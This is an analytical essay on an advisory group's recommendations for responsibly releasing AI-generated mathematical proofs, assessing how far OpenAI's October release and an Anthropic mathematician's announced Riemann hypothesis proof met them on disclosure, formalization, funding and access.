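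In the same rule, AGMAI strongly recommended that labs stop using mathematical results to market their models. It wrote that the practice has "substantial negative externalities", an economist's term for harms that fall on other people. When a company announces a result for publicity, mathematicians have to drop other work to read the proof and trace its sources.

The rule on disclosure covers the model's name, the prompts, a chain of thought (summarized if necessary), the time taken and the estimated computing cost. AGMAI also encouraged labs to publish the model's unedited first drafts. This information helps readers judge how much people contributed, which was unclear in February's First Proof answers and again when OpenAI's staff described the Navier–Stokes work to Tristan Buckmaster. A single prompt might explain a simple result, but the prompts would be only a small part of the record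 for the Navier–Stokes proof, which involved thousands of agents.

None of the five rules requires a lab to disclose what it trained the model on. So even if OpenAI had followed all of them in September, Buckmaster would not have known whether it had trained the model on his and Levent Alpöge's drafts.

Under the rule on formalization, each proof should have a computer-checkable version as far as possible, so that specialists don't have to hunt for errors in hundreds of long papers. The group wanted each Lean proof to come with several extra files. The most important is a challenge file for Comparator, the tool that checks whether a proof establishes the agreed statement. The group also suggested data linking each part of the written proof to the matching code, so that a reader who gets stuck on a sentence can find the exact step.

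If formalizing a proof would cause unacceptable delay, a lab can publish first and state clearly what the computer has checked. For instance, the check might cover the new argument but assume some standard theorems. AGMAI did not specify who should write the challenge file, so a lab could write its own.

Under the last of the five rules, which covers selection, a lab should document how it came to use AI on each problem it solved. For Navier–Stokes, that would include the rumour that led OpenAI to start its agents, which the company did disclose. When a lab releases many results at once, it should also publish a document that lists them all, explains how it chose the problems and reports how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models tried and failed to solve. Readers could then estimate a success rate.

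The phrase "comparable difficulty" is a weak point in this rule, because a lab could improve its apparent success rate by classing its failures as harder. A complete list of the problems the lab tried would remove the need to judge difficulty. It would also show rivals which problems remain unsolved, although most of them are already on public lists.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

Mathematicians had mostly been studying the labs' proofs unpaid. AGMAI therefore asked labs to support this work and the search for applications, and to spend more when the results are more important or more complex. Alonso's (2026) Spanish summary on a computational logic blog, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, mentions grants and conferences as ways to spend the money.

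AGMAI wanted separate nonprofit institutions, rather than itself or the labs, to decide which projects get funding. This prevents labs from rewarding friendly mathematicians and the nine advisers from steering money to their own colleagues. The institutions would be ones that already exist and have procedures for awarding money, which saves the time needed to set up a new one. The wording does not exclude the IAS, which hosts the group and funds team projects of its own, so a strict separation would need another rule.

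The labs would still decide how much to give and when to stop. A department that hires three postdocs with a lab's money has a reason not to annoy the lab, even if the money comes through a foundation. An endowment or a multi-year commitment would reduce that pressure.

A rough calculation suggests that a large AI company could afford the work. Refereeing the 722 papers that OpenAI published the following week might take one person about 50 years, which would cost $5 million if a postdoctoral researcher costs $100,000 a year. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes proof alone. Understanding a proof well enough to teach it takes much longer than refereeing it, so the real cost could be several times higher.

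### Access to the models

AGMAI also commented on who should have access to powerful models. Matteo Capucci (2026) summarised the point on Mathstodon, writing that the labs would help mathematics more if they "just gave equitable access to frontier models to all mathematicians". Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Alonso said the aim was to avoid a hierarchy in world science with a few well-supplied researchers at the top.

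With equal access, mathematicians could try the same model on the same problems and test a lab's account of what it can do, which would remove the main reason for AGMAI's opening request. But a mathematician at a small university would still need a computing budget, and could not match what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

Giving every mathematician access to the strongest model would not preserve open problems for students either, because many more people could then solve a doctoral student's problem before the student did. But the student could at least try the model first to see whether it solves the problem, which was not possible while only OpenAI had the answers.

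### How mathematicians reacted

The first reactions focused on the opening request. On 30 September, the morning after publication, Capucci wrote "I quite like it" and approved of AGMAI first inviting the labs not to do this work at all. He also welcomed its remark about the harm to mathematicians. theHigherGeometer posted the opening paragraph that day without comment. These are only two people, and no one has surveyed opinion since the recommendations appeared.

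A week later, the Association for Human Mathematics said the request to stop was the "central premise" of AGMAI's position, and it treated OpenAI's decision to carry on as a rejection of that whole position. This reading overstates AGMAI's opposition to the labs. AGMAI did put the request first and wrote that it wanted to be clear about it "from the start", but it also gave detailed instructions in case labs refused, which it would not have needed if it had expected them to comply. The association also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, which AGMAI had not done.

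András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, took a different view in October, though he was not replying to AGMAI in particular. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admitted that he too feared for mathematicians' jobs, but thought many recent statements confused this fear with the purpose of research. He argued that people should keep the ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not preserve unsolved problems "merely to protect a familiar way of working". He saw the goal as enlarging public knowledge and understanding, whether the discoveries came from people, AI or both.

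This objection is stronger against the medallists' declaration than against AGMAI's advice. The medallists wanted to protect open problems as places where people learn. AGMAI objected to labs solving them with private models, and asked that any results become public as soon as possible. Juhász's goal of public knowledge supports that request. He and AGMAI would disagree mainly if a lab could solve an important problem now with a private model it was not ready to share. AGMAI would ask the lab to wait, while Juhász's argument suggests that it should solve the problem and publish the answer.

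## Did OpenAI follow the advice?

OpenAI followed some of the advice. It refused AGMAI's first request, to stop trying advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It did publish its results soon after the recommendations appeared, and it reported how many problems the model had tried. On most other points it did some of what the group had asked, often giving details for only a few results, or an average, when AGMAI had wanted details for each one.

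### What OpenAI released

OpenAI posted the papers in a GitHub repository on 6 October, fifteen days after announcing that the results existed and a week after AGMAI's recommendations. News reports give different totals mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Research problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 372 | Problems on which OpenAI reported a result, complete or partial |
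| About 234 | Full solutions, at 63% of the 372 |
| 722 | Manuscripts on the day of release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |

The release contains almost two manuscripts for every problem, partly because some proofs depend on other new papers in it. The "over 700 files" that the Association for Human Mathematics complained about are these manuscripts, not 700 solved problems.

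OpenAI gave the figure of 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). It therefore reported no results for about 3,600 of the problems. On 21 September it had said that the model had resolved more than 100. The October figure for full solutions is more than twice that, either because the model had kept working or because OpenAI had counted more cautiously in September.

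The counts of formalized proofs are harder to reconcile. *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French article that Actu Alt Plus published two days after the release, reports that 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%) had been checked in Lean. Signal Desk, citing The Verge, gave 300 of 719 (42%). OpenAI had said that it would add more formalizations, so the counts may come from different days. They may also use different criteria. Signal Desk counted papers whose main results were formalized, and those papers can contain other claims that no computer has checked. On either count, most of the papers had no Lean proof of their main result.

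OpenAI said it had obtained most of the results by giving one prompt to one AI agent, but had used about 10,000 agents at once for the Navier–Stokes proof (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

TechSpot wrote that OpenAI had reported advances related to three of the five remaining Millennium problems, though it had not solved all three. One advance was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2, so this was only a partial result, but nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that for a human it would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

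### The release, rule by rule

| AGMAI asked labs to | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended doing so | Not met |
| Publish results as soon as possible | Published a week after the recommendations | Met |
| Use a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a public list of changes | Partly met |
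| Name the model | Identified it only as the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof | Partly met |
| Publish the prompts | Described the prompting in general terms | Partly met |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Published ten summaries | Partly met |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Estimated the computing, on average about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Partly met |
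| Report failed attempts | Gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000 | Met |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Shared Lean proofs for 162 or 300 papers, depending on the count | Partly met |
| Cite the papers where related ideas first appeared | Left gaps, and promised better citations in future | Partly met |
| Write papers in the usual mathematical style | Promised better exposition in future | Partly met |
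| Pay for work on understanding the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs | Partly met |

OpenAI wrote that it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives" that would meet the group's guidelines, which implies that its GitHub repository did not. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, owns GitHub. OpenAI can also delete papers from the repository, though it could hardly do so unnoticed, because anyone can keep a copy. The bigger weakness is that the repository may not last, and someone who cites one of these papers in 2040 will need it to still be there. OpenAI may have had few good alternatives at short notice, because preprint servers generally expect a human author to take responsibility for each paper, and most of these papers had no such author.

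The model's missing name matters little while nobody outside OpenAI can use the model. The prompts matter more, but OpenAI did not include them in its list of the extra details it was publishing. Readers know that most results came from one prompt, without people coaching the model along the way, but they would need the wording to see whether the prompt had suggested a method.

OpenAI disclosed less about each result in October than it had in August, in three ways. In August it published the model's account of how it had reached each of ten solutions. In October it again published ten accounts, though there were 372 problems. It formalized every result in August, but fewer than half of the papers in October. It also estimated the cost of the August solutions in dollars, whereas in October it reported three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Subscribers can easily picture that figure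 but can't convert it into money, because they pay by the month. If "result" means one of the 372 problems, the successful work took about 1,100 hours.

The clearest improvement was that OpenAI this time reported the number of problems it attempted, as Willison had asked in August. AGMAI had also wanted labs to explain how they chose the problems and whether the ones they failed to solve were as hard as the ones they solved. OpenAI mentioned only "statistics about the number of attempted problems" in its post, so the verdict of "met" applies only to the count.

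"Partly met" is generous for the writing. AGMAI had told labs to do the best they could with the models they had. OpenAI had a week after the recommendations appeared, or about 100 of the 722 papers a day. People could not have rewritten them that quickly, but a model probably could have produced a better draft of each. OpenAI's promise to improve citations and exposition in future releases suggests that it knew these papers were not good enough. Calegari later called them atrociously written, though one mathematician's opinion can't settle the quality of all 722.

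OpenAI did not give an amount, date or host for the workshops, or say who would choose the projects. AGMAI wanted existing nonprofit institutions to make that choice. If OpenAI picks the topics and speakers itself, it will be funding efforts to understand the results while ignoring the group's main condition. The company's phrase was "major results produced by AI", so most of the 372 may get no workshop.

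AGMAI had also strongly recommended that labs stop using mathematical results as marketing. OpenAI's tone did change on this point. It had begun its September post with the number of problems solved. In the October post it gave no total and named no solved problems, though reporters found the impressive numbers anyway.

### Why OpenAI kept testing

OpenAI did not mention AGMAI's request to stop in its October post, but it defended the practice. It wrote that it was working to release the model responsibly, and that testing its unreleased models on scientific problems helps it build research tools faster. TechSpot compared this with the request and concluded that the company had not accepted every recommendation.

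The defence is somewhat persuasive. A company should know what a model can do before millions of people use it, and unsolved problems make a good test because the model cannot have memorized the answers.

It is a much weaker reason for trying 4,000 of them. The model produced a reportable result on about 9% of the problems. With a random sample of 400, OpenAI could have estimated that rate to within about three percentage points, which is accurate enough for most product decisions. The company might reply that the rare successes are the most informative, because a proof like the one about the zeta function shows the limit of what the model can do, which an average does not. Finding such successes requires trying many hard problems. But then OpenAI is searching for discoveries as well as evaluating a product, and AGMAI had asked labs not to search for discoveries with models that nobody else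 can use.

Releasing the model would remove most of the disagreement. OpenAI gave no date for this on 6 October.

### Errors found within a day

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used.

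One of the withdrawn papers was about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, which are eight-dimensional spaces defined by polynomial equations. Weil classes are a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium problems, so the error may have undone part of one of OpenAI's best-known advances. The paper's folder name includes the date 18 September. If the model finished the paper then, OpenAI had 18 days to find the mistake before publication. The mistake was found within a day after publication.

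The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated one outdated reference. A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would correct mistakes promptly or withdraw a paper it could not repair. The company regarded this as an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, the spokesperson said.

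Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn. That rate is low, about 0.4%, but it is only a minimum for the error rate, because nobody could have read all the papers in a day. Those without Lean proofs are the most likely to contain further errors. A mistake in a shared construction can also invalidate several results, so a reader who relies on one paper has to check the others it uses.

OpenAI handled the errors well, attaching an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper and recording the changes publicly, as AGMAI had asked of a repository. The October corrections are less reassuring about credit. Only one concerned a reference, and missing citations are harder to find than sign errors because usually only someone who knows the earlier paper will notice them.

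### Did OpenAI borrow the group's legitimacy?

The Association for Human Mathematics published its statement on the day of the withdrawals. It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's first request, and of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The association also rejected OpenAI's view that the release advanced mathematics, writing that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". It described releasing so many papers at once as "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship.

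OpenAI's wording was more careful than the charge suggests. It wrote that it had been consulting the group "to develop best practices" and had "drawn on their advice" and its public recommendations, but it did not say that AGMAI had approved the release or checked the results. In September, OpenAI had described the group as helping to guide the "review" of results, a word it did not use in October. It also linked to the recommendations, which open with the request to stop, so readers could see what OpenAI had refused.

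Still, OpenAI introduced the group in the second sentence of its post and never told readers that it had turned down the group's first request. This affected press coverage. TechSpot wrote that OpenAI "said it followed" the recommendations of a group that it had "recently helped assemble". In fact, OpenAI said only that it had drawn on the advice, and the mathematicians set up the group themselves. TechSpot reported the refusal later in its article, but a reader who stopped early would have thought that a panel of leading mathematicians supported the release. Hairer had expected this kind of spin when he joined the group.

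The association's other complaints are weaker. The charge of "total disregard" is hard to reconcile with the published count of attempts, the formal proofs and the recorded corrections. Most research begins without anyone asking for it, and mathematicians such as Kontorovich clearly thought that some of the results mattered. Releasing hundreds of papers at once did not go against AGMAI's advice either. The group had asked for results as soon as possible and had written a rule for labs that publish many together, so the association's objection on that point applies to AGMAI as well as to OpenAI.

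Terence Tao published the statement on his blog, and the Chinese report mentioned this in its headline. Tao labelled it a guest post, as he had done with AGMAI's own announcement two weeks earlier, so publishing it does not show that he wanted mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

AGMAI does not seem to have published a verdict on the October release. The nine members were in the best position to say which of their recommendations OpenAI had followed, and without a statement from them, the company and its critics could each describe the advice in the way that suited them. A short table from AGMAI after each release, showing which recommendations had been followed, would be enough. The members might reasonably fear that grading companies would turn them into the certifying body they had refused to be, but they could grade a release without judging any proofs.

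### The delayed release in late October

The group did press OpenAI later that month to publish another release without waiting for the Lean formalization. This was consistent with AGMAI's September advice, which lets a lab publish first if formalizing a proof would take too long.

After the sign error, OpenAI had an obvious reason to be more careful. A finished Lean proof would have prevented the October withdrawals, and another withdrawal would have been embarrassing. But while the company waited, only a few scientists it had chosen could work with the results. OpenAI's decision in early October to put speed ahead of formal checking fit AGMAI's advice, but its decision a few weeks later to put checking first did not.

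### Anthropic and the Riemann hypothesis

AGMAI also offers its advice to other AI companies, and the next major test of its recommendations came from Anthropic. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician from the Navier–Stokes dispute, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

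Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had accepted every step. The release therefore did better on formalization than OpenAI's October release.

It did much worse on explanation. Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). He published the code on his personal website, without a paper (TechSpot, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, 2026). No AI lab owns that site, but it isn't a scholarly repository and doesn't give the proof a permanent identifier. Whether the work also went against the request to stop depends on whether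 outsiders could use the version of Claude that he used.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) said that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or be responsible for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The objection about correctness was no longer persuasive after the independent checks came in the following day, but the other two stand. AGMAI's rules do not deal with this case very well. Under them, a lab should publish as soon as possible and produce a conventional paper, but Alpöge could not do both. He could either publish a proof that nobody could read or withhold the answer to the best-known question in mathematics. Withholding it would have repeated what OpenAI did in September.

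It is unclear whether Anthropic or Google has consulted the group. OpenAI at least asked for advice and can now be held to it. The recommendations apply just as much to a lab that never asks, but such a lab can't be accused of ignoring its advisers.

Alpöge's announcement also changed the value of OpenAI's most admired result, its proof that the zeta function has no zeros above 7/8. The announcement came 45 days after OpenAI published that proof, and the new theorem was stronger. Anyone who only wanted to know where the zeros are no longer needed OpenAI's paper. But the paper is 199 pages long, which a specialist can read in a few months, so it may be more useful than the proof of the stronger theorem to mathematicians who want to learn something about why the zeros are where they are. It may also be a good subject for one of the workshops that OpenAI promised.
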